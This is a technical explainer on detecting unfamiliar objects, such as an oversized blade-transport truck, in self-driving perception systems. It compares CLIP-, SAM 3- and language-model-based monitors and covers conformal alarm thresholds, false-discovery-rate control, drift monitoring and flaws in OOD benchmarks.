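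Even so, adding the names of outlier classes helps. In the BDD100K comparison by Görnhardt and colleagues, outlier label exposure (OLE), which does this, reached an AUROC of 78.1% on COCO, compared with 55.8% for MCM. CLIPN, which trains CLIP to match images with statements of what they do not show, reached 92.1%. On OpenImages, however, CLIPN scored 85.8%, barely more than OLE's 85.4%.

A better name solves only part of the problem for the driver behind the blade truck. A confident "truck" label is correct, but it omits the truck's length, the trailer's path through the bend and the position of the blade's tip. "Truck carrying an oversized load" gives the planner a reason to keep its distance, but still doesn't provide the vehicle's outline. That description is also unlikely to match output B, because the crop contains only the cab.

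### Asking another model to find the same object

A segmentation model that accepts text can provide both a name and a location. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, present a version of Meta's Segment Anything Model that takes a short phrase, such as "truck", and outlines every matching object in the image. Görnhardt and colleagues use it to check a detector's output, in a method they call SAM3-O2D2:

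1. Run the car's detector, which outputs boxes and class names.
2. Prompt SAM 3 once for each class the detector found.
3. For each of the detector's boxes, look for a SAM 3 box of the same class that overlaps it by at least 20%. Overlap here means the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.
4. Accept the object if SAM 3's confidence in such a box exceeds a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

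For example, a detector labels an elephant "cow". SAM 3, prompted with "cow", finds nothing at that position, so the method flags the elephant. Neither model needs extra training.

The method would treat the three outputs for the blade truck differently. For output A, the box around the whole combination, SAM 3 should find a truck in the same place, so the method would accept it. For output C, SAM 3 should find no bus, so the method would flag it.

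Whether the method flags output B depends on how much of the truck SAM 3 outlines. If SAM 3's box is 1,100 pixels wide and the detector's cab-only box is 150 pixels wide and equally high, they overlap by 14% and the method flags the cab. It would accept the cab if the cab took up a quarter of the width, or if SAM 3 outlined only the cab. At its best, SAM3-O2D2 detects the vision system's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, and does not flag a correctly boxed truck.

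An analysis of SAM3-O2D2's false alarms supports this reading. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar detections in the PASCAL-VOC test, the method flagged the other 5%. Detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it, made up 4.73 of those 5 percentage points. The remaining 0.27 points came from real, correctly labelled objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm.

The detection results are also far better than those of the methods based on image features. SAM3-O2D2 had an FPR95 of 4.3% on the full BDD100K test, averaged over COCO and OpenImages. Lee and colleagues measured 28.3% with PLUM on the same type of detector. Unlike PLUM, however, SAM3-O2D2 requires a second, much larger model.

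Part of the improvement comes from the choice of test images. Görnhardt and colleagues also tried dropping the overlap requirement, so that a car anywhere in the picture would confirm every box labelled "car". On BDD100K with COCO, FPR95 fell from 4.55% to 1.99%, although this change should make the method worse. The unfamiliar photographs contain no objects from the familiar classes, so SAM 3 rarely finds a real car that could confirm a wrong box. On a motorway, a real car is nearly always in view and could confirm a box that wrongly labels an unusual trailer as a car.

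Another test used COCO photographs in which familiar and unfamiliar objects appear together, with a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC. FPR95 was 16.2% with the 20% overlap requirement and 20.6% without it. It was 6.6% in the standard test, which used the same detector but had familiar and unfamiliar objects in separate photographs. The mixed photographs are a better guide to what a car would face, although they are not road scenes.

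Performance also depends on object size. In the standard PASCAL-VOC test with COCO, FPR95 was 3.7% for large objects and 21.7% for small ones, so distant vehicles would probably be harder to check. SAM 3 can also apply a name too broadly or too narrowly. It confirmed a pineapple as a "potted plant" and failed to find a "chair" where the object was closer to an armchair. The name "truck" could lead to similar errors with road rollers and motorhomes.

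Like the box scores, SAM3-O2D2 can't flag an object that the detector missed.

### Judging an object together with its surroundings

*UNI-OOD* (2026) keeps CLIP's comparison with class names but adds evidence from the rest of the image. For each detected object, the method takes these steps:

1. Crop the object, and make a second image in which the object is masked out.
2. Process the two images with identical copies of CLIP's image network.
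3. Give more weight to the parts of the object that CLIP attends to and that fit the class name, and to the parts of the background that are relevant to the object.
4. Combine the two results and compare them with the name of each known class. Flag the object if even the best match falls below a threshold.

CLIP stays unchanged, but the small networks that combine the features need training on familiar objects. For BDD100K, the method used ten examples per class.

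The same model can also handle a whole photograph, which it treats as a scene with one object. With ImageNet as the familiar data and 16 examples per class, UNI-OOD averaged an AUROC of 96.8% and an FPR95 of 15.9% on this task. Earlier methods handled either single objects or whole images well, according to the *UNI-OOD* abstract, and image-level methods usually assumed one dominant object.

The table compares text-based methods on objects from BDD100K. It also includes RONIN, a method from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). RONIN repaints each object as the class the detector predicted, then compares the original with the new version. If the detector called a deer a pedestrian, RONIN would paint a pedestrian in its place, and the mismatch would raise an alarm. RONIN would repaint the blade truck as another truck.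 The two might look different, but CLIP could still score both as similar to "truck".

| Method | Training for the familiar classes | COCO: AUROC | COCO: FPR95 | OpenImages: AUROC | OpenImages: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 55.8% | 95.6% | 57.1% | 92.2% |
| OLE | None | 78.1% | 57.1% | 85.4% | 40.0% |
| RONIN | None | 92.9% | 26.0% | 91.9% | 23.3% |
| UNI-OOD | Ten examples per class | 95.9% | 11.3% | 98.5% | 3.7% |
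| SAM3-O2D2 | None | 98.5% | 4.6% | 98.4% | 5.0% |

Görnhardt and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. Their own figures in the table come from a small test with 200 BDD100K images, but their figures from the full test set are similar. RONIN did much worse on the full set, where its FPR95 on COCO was 57.9%.

UNI-OOD uses the background, so it may partly recognise the image collection instead of the object, as SAFE seemed to do. Removing the step that relates the object to its background lowered UNI-OOD's AUROC on OpenImages from 98.5% to 96.0%. The lost information could be useful context or just a sign of a different image collection. On the road, the blade truck has the same background as any other truck, so its surroundings would tend to support the label "truck".

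UNI-OOD depends heavily on how it handles text. Joining the names of background objects with commas, instead of using the method's own way of combining them, raised FPR95 on OpenImages from 3.7% to 12.7%.

### Describing the scene to a language model

Some scenes are dangerous even though the system has labelled every object correctly. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) describes a Tesla that was following a truck loaded with switched-off traffic lights. The system mistakenly treated them as working signals, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Because they were real traffic lights, a detector of unfamiliar objects should have accepted them, and SAM 3 would have confirmed that they were traffic lights.

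Elhafsi and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of things that are ordinary on their own. Their monitor looks for such combinations in three steps:

1. An object detector that accepts text searches the image for a long list of objects and situations, such as a vehicle "near the road" or "on the bridge".
2. A program inserts the matches into a prompt that describes the driving task and includes examples of mistakes a car might make.
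3. A language model works through the description step by step and reports anything that could cause an error.

The team tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 20 normal scenes with stop signs or traffic lights, 16 with a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or poster, 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 with a strange object in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The misleading signs and lights made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

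Elhafsi and colleagues report that the monitor's identification of semantic anomalies generally agreed with human judgement. They also compared it with two conventional OOD detectors and found that the methods caught different kinds of anomaly. The scenes were handmade to contain either a clear anomaly or none, so they can't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic.

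Given the description "truck carrying a wind-turbine blade on a bend", a language model could flag that the load may swing across the lane marking, which no similarity score does. But if the list of objects in step 1 lacks "wind-turbine blade", the description may be only "truck on the road", leaving the language model without the information it needs to identify this risk.

The monitor's explanation may also be plausible but wrong. The monitor has no access to the driving software and no data on its particular weaknesses, so its account of what might cause an error is only a guess. Elhafsi and colleagues saw the effect of this in a second experiment, with a robot arm that had learned to move objects. The monitor's explanations matched what people would expect, but the robot often failed for erratic or inexplicable reasons. Likewise, a sensible description of a swinging trailer is not evidence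 that the car has measured the trailer correctly.

### Unusual examples of ordinary things

Newer models take the image directly, so nobody has to list the possible objects beforehand. They still have to detect the objects, and Lin and colleagues tested how well they detect common objects that are hard to recognise. The images came from two collections of everyday photographs and two driving datasets, nuScenes and Cityscapes. The nuScenes part drew on 6,019 front-camera images.

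To find hard examples, the team used two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each labelled object matched its name. An object went into the hard set if both models gave it a poor match, and into an easier set if only one did. People then checked samples. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them on the hard set. For each object, one question asked whether the image contained it and another asked whether the image did not contain it, so a model couldn't do well by always answering "yes".

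Accuracy on the hard set was 20% to 30% lower than on ordinary examples for most of the ten models. Recall, the share of objects present that a model reported, was around 90% on ordinary examples. On the hard set it fell by 26 to 43 percentage points for several models, and two of them missed more than half of the objects. The objects all belonged to familiar categories, such as cars and people.

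The size of the drop partly reflects how the team chose the examples. Objects that CLIP fails to match are likely to be difficult for other models too, especially those that use CLIP's image network. The tested models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, and newer ones may do better. Still, given these results, we shouldn't assume that a model trained on much of the web will recognise every truck.

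Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models, but it did not reduce missed objects, which are the errors that matter most here. For Gemini and two versions of InternVL, it raised accuracy by about 10% on the hard set and lowered it by 2% to 3% on the easier set. Most of the benefit came from fewer false claims that an object was present. Precision rose by 12% to 23%, while recall stayed the same or fell slightly.

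Reasoning also takes time. SAM3-O2D2 needs about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre processor, and a car at 25 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in that time. SAM 3's image network takes 63 milliseconds of this and runs once per image, however many classes the detector finds. To limit the rest, Görnhardt and colleagues suggest prompting for at most three classes, those with the lowest average confidence, and accepting detections of other classes unchecked. In busy traffic, a car using this limit could skip the check on a confident "truck" detection.

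Elhafsi and colleagues checked the scene twice per second. At the same speed, a car travels 12.5 metres between checks, and further while the language model produces its answer. If a model had taken three seconds (an illustrative figure) to report the Williston semitrailer correctly after it came into view, the car would still have had about 130 metres left, enough to stop. If the first answer had been wrong and the second had taken another three seconds, the car would have had only about 33 metres left. Engineers who use such a model therefore also need a faster monitor running alongside it.

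## Setting the alarm threshold

A fast monitor can score every object in every frame, but each score can trigger a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor makes ten decisions a second on each of 20 familiar objects, or 720,000 decisions an hour. The usual benchmark threshold accepts 95% of familiar objects, so the monitor would raise 36,000 false alarms an hour.

Suppose also that an unusual trailer appears once per 100 hours and stays in view for ten seconds, so the detector scores it 100 times. In the BDD100K test by Lee and colleagues, PLUM caught about 76% of unfamiliar objects at this threshold. At that rate, a detector would raise about 76 true flags for the trailer and 3.6 million false ones in 100 hours, so about one flag in 47,000 would be true.

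For one false alarm per 100 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 72 million. A good FPR95 is little evidence of how a detector performs at such a strict threshold. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 76% of unfamiliar inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 0.07% of them at one in 72 million.

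The benchmark threshold can also be too lenient. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out that on OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD tests, thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images can accept 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones.

### From a score to a known error rate

Engineers can choose the false-alarm rate directly by using the conformal p-value that PLUM computes within its box groups: u = (1 + number of reference scores no higher than the new one) / (n + 1). The detector raises an alarm if u is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. The n reference scores must come from familiar objects that were not used to train the network or fit the score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses the method in detail.

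A familiar object triggers a false alarm with probability at most α if its score and the n reference scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank, and u ≤ α exactly when it is among the lowest l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. The chance of that is l/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only raise u, so they can't make alarms more likely.

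With 999 references and α = 1%, for example, l is 10 and the chance is 10/1,000. The proof works for any score, however bad. A score of random numbers would also give 1% false alarms, but it would catch only 1% of unfamiliar objects.

With n reference objects, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in 72 million requires about 72 million reference objects. The car produces that many scores in 100 hours, but a vehicle in view for ten seconds contributes 100 of them, and those 100 are far from independent.

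The references also must not include unfamiliar objects. With the minimum number of references, the lowest reference score is the threshold. If 100 hours of recordings contain one blade truck and nobody removes it, the next blade truck will raise an alarm only if it scores lower than the first. People should therefore check the lowest-scoring references, but they must leave in ordinary vehicles that look odd. Removing those would raise the threshold and cause more false alarms than planned.

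Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on the road. Lee and colleagues prove that, even without it, the false-alarm rate is at most α + δ, where δ measures how much more often new familiar boxes get low scores than the references do. With PLUM, the largest δ they measured in any group was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 49 when all boxes shared one set of references. Some groups were small, so part of the measured δ is chance. But at a target of one in 72 million, even a δ of 0.001 percentage points would allow 720 times as many false alarms as intended.

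Even when exchangeability holds, α is the false-alarm rate averaged over all the reference sets engineers might have collected, so the actual rate with their one set can be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 references and α = 10%, the actual rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15%. With n references, the spread of the actual rate relative to α is roughly 1/√(nα). It is largest when the threshold depends only on the lowest score, and the actual rate is then more than twice the target about 14% of the time.

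Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 references, one version of the correction raises the lowest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. The target of one in 72 million would then require about 330 million references. But the bound holds for every threshold at once, so engineers can look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

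### Deciding once per vehicle

Setting the threshold takes fewer references if the detector makes one decision per vehicle instead of one per frame. Tracking software links the boxes around the same object in successive frames into a track. With 20 objects in view at a time, each for ten seconds, there are 7,200 tracks an hour. One false alarm per 100 hours is then one in 720,000 tracks, or 1.4 in a million, so at least 720,000 reference tracks are needed.

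Those tracks take 100 hours to record. In general, promising one false alarm per H hours requires at least H hours of representative driving. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, records 1,000 hours daily, so collecting the data is feasible.

Making fewer decisions does not reduce false alarms enough. A 5% false-alarm rate would still produce 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The threshold must be much stricter, but the detector would then miss nearly all out-of-distribution inputs unless its score separated them from in-distribution inputs better than a single-frame score does.

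### Combining frames

Averaging a track's scores removes some of the noise from blur, glare and badly placed boxes. How much it helps depends on the correlation between frames. If every pair of frames has correlation ρ, averaging m frames reduces the noise as much as averaging this many independent ones:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

However large m becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. The table shows the effect for 100 frames, again assuming Gaussian scores and a detector that catches 76% at a 5% false-alarm rate in a single frame:

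| Correlation between frames | Equivalent independent frames | Unfamiliar vehicles caught at one false alarm per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1% |

Scores are highly correlated across frames when the cause of a low score stays with the vehicle. A van with ladders on its roof looks slightly odd in every frame, and averaging the scores does not change that. Likewise, if the blade truck's features match an ordinary truck's, 100 frames are no better than one. Frames from different distances and angles help more than consecutive ones, so a bend in the road that gradually reveals the trailer is useful.

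Engineers should not combine the frames' p-values as if they were independent. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, multiplies them and compares the product with what independent tests would give. If the 100 frames were exact copies of each other, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 31% rate. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method can fail even for independent objects, because their p-values share references. With three times as many test objects as references, the 5% rate becomes 20.5%.

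A safer method is to compute one combined score per track and rank it among the combined scores of reference tracks. The proof above then applies to whole tracks, however correlated the frames within them are.

Ten seconds may be too long to wait for the full average, so the detector can update the average with every frame. To set the threshold, engineers record the lowest value that the running average reached on each reference track. A new track triggers an alarm as soon as its average ranks low enough among those values. Averages of two or three frames vary a lot, so it makes sense to start after about half a second.

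Lee and colleagues leave combining frames to future work. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tested conformal anomaly detection on emergency braking and self-driving in a simulator, and reported very few false alarms and short delays. Ordinary traffic usually varies less in a simulator than on a real road, so these results are only weak evidence that the method would work as well in a fleet.

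### Separate thresholds for separate conditions

A single threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate on average and still be unusable in some conditions. Suppose 95% of driving is in clear weather, with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and 5% is in snow, with one per 5.5 hours. The overall rate is about one per 100 hours, but the rate in snow is about 18 times higher.

The remedy is to rank tracks recorded in snow only against reference tracks recorded in snow. Each condition then needs its own 100 hours of recordings. Since snow makes up 5% of driving, collecting 100 hours of it takes 2,000 hours of driving. Engineers can therefore do this only for the few conditions that change the scores most.

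A detector can also use a separate threshold for each predicted class. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) describes one test of whether an image fits any familiar class and another of whether it fits the class the network predicted. The second test suits a horse-drawn carriage labelled "truck" better, because it compares the carriage only with trucks. It also prevents a class with unusually varied scores from determining the threshold for the others.

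### Limiting false alarms over time

If the false-alarm rate per track is fixed, the expected number of false alarms is that rate times the number of familiar tracks. This holds even if the tracks are correlated, although the alarms may then come in clusters. Fixing the rate does not limit the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians call the average of that share over many repetitions the false discovery rate (FDR).

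The standard way to control FDR, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts a whole batch of p-values before deciding which to flag. A car has to decide as each vehicle appears. Chen and Arias-Castro (2017), in *Sequential Multiple Testing*, study two procedures for this situation, one of which is LOND. It sets the alarm level for track t at

α_t = β_t (D + 1)

where D is the number of alarms so far. Engineers fix the values β_t in advance so that they add up to the target FDR, say 5%.

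Ma, Zou and Liu (2025), in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generalise LOND and prove that their version, g-LOND, controls FDR however the p-values depend on each other. This is useful on the road because vehicles in the same rain tend to get low scores together. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, note that leading p-value methods control FDR only under specific kinds of dependence that rarely occur in practice. They report that e-LOND, another procedure that allows any dependence, misses many more real anomalies.

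Rare objects make FDR control very demanding. If 95% of alarms must be real and there is one real trailer per 100 hours, the detector can raise only one false alarm per 1,900 hours, even if it catches every trailer. Until the first alarm, D is zero, so the levels for the first 720,000 tracks can add up to at most 5%. That averages one in 14.4 million per track, 20 times as strict as allowing one false alarm per 100 hours.

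*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) proposes a method that can still detect anomalies when they are rare, and claims that existing methods lack this ability. A better procedure can detect more anomalies with the same number of permitted false alarms, but it cannot raise that number.

LOND also becomes more lenient after every alarm, real or false. If snow causes nine false alarms, the next level is ten times what it would have been without them. A fixed limit per hour is therefore safer for alarms that make a car brake. FDR control is better suited to choosing recordings for annotators, who can tolerate some false alarms but waste time if most of the recordings are ordinary.

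### Weighing the two errors

One false alarm per 100 hours was an arbitrary target. A better one depends on the cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary stop, and the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has the lower expected cost when

p(s | unfamiliar) / p(s | familiar) > (cost of false alarm / cost of miss) × (familiar tracks / unfamiliar tracks)

where s is the track's score. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and one track in 720,000 is unfamiliar, the score has to be at least 720 times as likely for an unfamiliar vehicle as for a familiar one. Here are the resulting thresholds for the detector in the earlier table with a frame correlation of 0.2:

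| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | False alarms per 100 hours | Unfamiliar vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.7 | 66% |
| 100 times | 6 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 42 | 90% |

The expected harm from a miss is the harm from a crash multiplied by the chance that the miss leads to one. A miss may be harmless, because the vision system may handle an unfamiliar truck correctly without any alarm. The chance of a crash is much higher for a trailer in the car's lane than for one on the opposite carriageway, so the threshold can depend on position. It can also depend on the response, with less evidence needed to leave a larger gap than to brake hard.

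The hardest term in the formula to estimate is p(s | unfamiliar), because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar vehicles. Vishwakarma and colleagues collect such a sample during operation. Their method first sends every input to a human expert, then later only the flagged inputs and a small random share of the accepted ones. If experts check 1% of accepted inputs and find three unfamiliar ones, the method counts them as 300. It then relaxes the threshold as far as possible while keeping the estimated share of missed unfamiliar inputs, plus a safety margin, below a limit such as 5%.

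A fleet's reviewers could check trucks in recordings, though nobody can check one while the car is approaching it. At one trailer per 100 hours, collecting 300 examples would take 30,000 hours. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of unfamiliar objects stays the same. Limiting misses to 5% would cause the detector with a frame correlation of 0.2 to raise about 1.6 false alarms an hour.

### When familiar traffic changes

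A threshold set in one city may not work in another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists causes of drift, including blurred camera images, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, and more rain or fog than the engineers planned for. Familiar vehicles then score lower than the references did, and the alarm rate rises.

If snow lowers every track's combined score by one standard deviation, the share of familiar tracks with p-values below 5% rises from 5% to 26%. The relative increase is much larger at the strict threshold, where false alarms become about 80 times as frequent, going from one per 100 hours to about one every 75 minutes.

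Real alarms are too rare to reveal smaller changes quickly. Engineers should instead count how many tracks have p-values below 5%, without treating them as alarms that the car acts on. With 7,200 tracks an hour, the expected count is 360, give or take 18 if the tracks are independent. A rise to 6% adds 72, enough to notice within an hour. Because tracks on the same road are not independent, engineers should compare the count with its usual variation from hour to hour. A count far below 360 is also a warning, since a fault such as a darkened image can make every input score as familiar.

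The pattern across the fleet helps identify the cause. A new camera changes the count on one car from the day it is installed, while snow changes it on every car in the area until the weather clears. The count also rises when cars enter a new city and stays high there, perhaps only for one class, such as a local type of bus. A single blade truck adds only one track to the count.

Recalibrating with reference tracks from the changed conditions will bring the alarm rate back down. Engineers first have to check that the vision system still finds and outlines vehicles correctly in those conditions. If it does not, the extra alarms were justified, and recalibrating would suppress them without fixing the vision system.

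## Testing whether the detector works

Engineers can set the alarm threshold using only familiar traffic. But to measure how many unfamiliar objects the detector catches at that threshold, they have to test it on unfamiliar objects, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose.

### How researchers benchmark detectors

For most published results, researchers treat one image collection as familiar and another as unfamiliar, score the images in both, and report AUROC and FPR95. OpenOOD does this for image classification on a large scale and sorts its unfamiliar collections into near and far. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that, in OpenOOD's results, the best detector changes from one benchmark to another. They measured nearness in CLIP's feature space instead of judging it by eye, and found that it depends on the familiar data. For example, photographs of house numbers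 were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs.

The standard test for road objects uses BDD100K for familiar images and, for unfamiliar ones, photographs from COCO and OpenImages that contain no object from any BDD100K class. Researchers run the same vision system on all of them and keep the boxes above a confidence threshold. Every box on a BDD100K image counts as familiar and every box on the other photographs as unfamiliar, whatever is inside it. Lee and colleagues had 206,339 familiar boxes, but only 2,382 unfamiliar ones from COCO and 1,312 from OpenImages. With 2,382 boxes, an FPR95 of 24% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, even if the boxes are independent. SAFE's half-point lead over PLUM in the earlier comparison is therefore too small to mean much.

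Truck is a known class in this protocol, so the unfamiliar set can't include any photograph with a truck in it. If a blade transport appears in a BDD100K test image, its box counts as familiar, and flagging it counts as a false alarm. The BDD100K results in the earlier sections therefore don't measure how well a detector flags unusual trailers. Engineers who tune a detector on this benchmark could make it more likely to accept them.

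### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

The rule against known classes is also hard to enforce. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. In Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images showed an object from an ImageNet class. The share was 57.0% in Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, and 25.6% in a collection of textures. Some of the overlap comes from similar classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is incidental, such as a zebra in an image of a striped texture.

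Detectors look worse than they are when a test set's "unfamiliar" images include familiar ones. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and flags every unfamiliar one. If 57% of the "unfamiliar" images are really familiar, its measured FPR95 will be about 54% instead of zero.

Contamination also penalises better classifiers. One photograph shows a pole beside an empty desert road, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the pole with high confidence, which counted as an error, while a weaker network missed it and gave a low confidence, which counted as a correct detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. They then built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves.

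Similarly, if an annotator for a trailer test marks an ordinary car transporter as a strange load, the detector will lose points for correctly accepting it.

### Telling collections apart by style

When familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections, a detector can separate them by differences in camera, lighting or compression. This fault inflates results, and PLUM's background boxes, described earlier, revealed some of it.

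In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) took both the familiar and the unfamiliar test objects from COCO. This was possible because their vision system had learned the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC, and COCO contains those classes and others.

| Score | FPR95, familiar from PASCAL-VOC | FPR95, both from COCO | AUROC, familiar from PASCAL-VOC | AUROC, both from COCO |
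|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.3% | 81.6% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Energy | 64.3% | 70.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Maximum logit | 63.9% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| VOS | 49.1% | 81.7% | 87.5% | 74.4% |

VOS, which trains on virtual outliers, scored almost 10 points of AUROC higher than the maximum logit in the usual test but 1.5 points lower in the new one.

The new test removed the difference in style between the groups, but it also took the familiar objects from a collection the vision system had not trained on. VOS may have done worse because it had been relying on style, or because it mistook familiar objects in a new style for unfamiliar ones. Testing a system trained on COCO, with both groups from COCO, would distinguish between these explanations. Either problem would matter on the road, where the same camera records the blade truck and the ordinary trucks, and may differ from the camera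 that recorded the training images. Caldarella and colleagues did not test BDD100K, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Objects that drop out of the count

AUROC and FPR95 cover only the objects the vision system put a box around. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a standard Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no confident box on 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO ones, so those photographs have no effect on the benchmark result. Even a box that does count may be on the wrong thing. In one photograph, the system missed the camels and drew a "car" box elsewhere.

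Montoya and colleagues removed images with familiar objects from the standard benchmark and sorted the unfamiliar photographs into three groups. Near and far are relative to PASCAL-VOC, so a zebra is near because it resembles a horse. The photographs for BDD100K form a third group, "farther", because they differ from road images even more. The team then compared the boxes with the labelled positions of the unfamiliar objects. An object can have one of three outcomes:

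- A box overlaps it by at least half, and the detector flags the box.
- A box overlaps it by at least half, but the detector accepts it as a known class.
- No box overlaps it by that much, so the system has ignored it.

On average, detectors flagged about 14% of the labelled objects in the near group. In the farther group, scores based on the system's output flagged about 3%, and scores based on its features flagged about 9%. Most of the remaining objects had no box. AUROC does not reflect these missing boxes, and one feature-based score had an AUROC of 96.6% with Faster R-CNN on the farther COCO photographs.

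The near objects were easier to find but also more likely to be mistaken for a known class. An image classifier doesn't have to find the object first, so near objects are just harder for it to recognize as unknown. An unusual trailer probably behaves like a near object, since the system will usually draw a box somewhere on the truck and may then accept it as a known class.

The percentages don't apply to a motorway, because they come from everyday photographs without traffic, and a road system is right to ignore many of the objects in them. Unlabelled objects also distort the count, because correctly flagging one counts as a false alarm. But the three outcomes are a good way to score any test of a road detector, because an object counts as missed if the detector draws no box around it.

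### Tests closer to a strange truck

CODA, described at the start, is closer to the blade truck case because it includes unusual examples of known classes, but it tests only whether the vision system finds them. To test an OOD detector on CODA, engineers would have to decide which of the unusual trucks should trigger an alarm and label them accordingly.

A simulator can show how a strange object affects driving. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes a situation that CARLA's standard scenarios lack. The 17 kinds of situation include animals crossing, vehicles parked at odd angles and roads blocked by trucks or hay bales. The team tested seven learned driving models, three times each.

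The models' success rates were lower on the changed routes, by a relative average of 22.8%. The rate for TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. The rate for a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the routes were drivable.

Several of the failures resemble the road incidents described earlier. TransFuser++ and another model often drew an oddly parked car at the angle CARLA normally parks cars, much as Waymo's software misjudged the pickup in Phoenix. TransFuser++ also failed to draw a box around obstacles plainly visible in its lidar data. On a fully blocked road, it detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

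Better detection would not have fixed all of these failures. The model PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its combined score for driving quality and success fell by 69.5% on the blocked roads.

*Fail2Drive* tests driving models that have no novelty detector. Engineers could add one and run every pair of routes, ordinary and changed, with and without its alarms. If the alarms are useful, the models should succeed on more of the changed routes and make no extra stops on the ordinary ones. CARLA's images are not fully realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to real roads. But engineers can also use the paired design with real trucks that differ mainly in their load.

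### Building a trailer test set

A test set for the blade truck could use the following procedure:

1. **Record familiar and strange trucks with the same fleet.** Use the same cameras, roads and seasons, so that style cannot separate the groups.
2. **Label the whole vehicle.** Mark everything from the cab to the tip of the load, and grade the vision system's output as A, B, C or no box at all.
3. **Match the trucks in pairs.** For each strange truck, find an ordinary one at a similar distance, angle and time of day. If only the strange trucks are on bends, the detector may be reacting to the bend.
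4. **Vary one property at a time.** Useful ones are the load, the overhang, the angle between tractor and trailer, the distance, the light, and how much other traffic hides. Simulated trucks can fill gaps, but engineers should report them separately.
5. **Include harmless oddities.** PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that was not in its path. An unusual paint scheme or a strange load on the opposite carriageway tests for the same kind of overreaction.
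6. **Fix the detector before the test.** The score, the layer and the threshold must not depend on the test trucks.

Engineers should also hold out whole types of vehicle from tuning. If they split the frames at random, the same blade truck can appear in both the tuning data and the test, and the detector only has to recognise it again. Suppose they have recorded trucks carrying blades, boats, transformers, bridge girders and house sections. They can tune the detector on four types, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every type.

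Caldarella and colleagues used a similar design. They divided COCO's objects into six groups, each with different unfamiliar classes, and kept one group for testing. A small network learned from human corrections on the other five groups, one after another. Its FPR95 on the held-out group fell from 40.4% to 25.0%, so learning about some unfamiliar classes helped with others. Engineers cannot be sure that a held-out type is new to a vision-language model trained on web photographs.

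AUROC alone is a poor measure for this test. Here are two illustrative detectors, each tested on 300 strange trucks:

| Vision system's output | Trucks | Flagged by detector 1 | Flagged by detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole truck boxed | 180 | 120 | 50 |
| B: cab only | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| C: wrong class | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| **All** | 300 | 150 | 150 |

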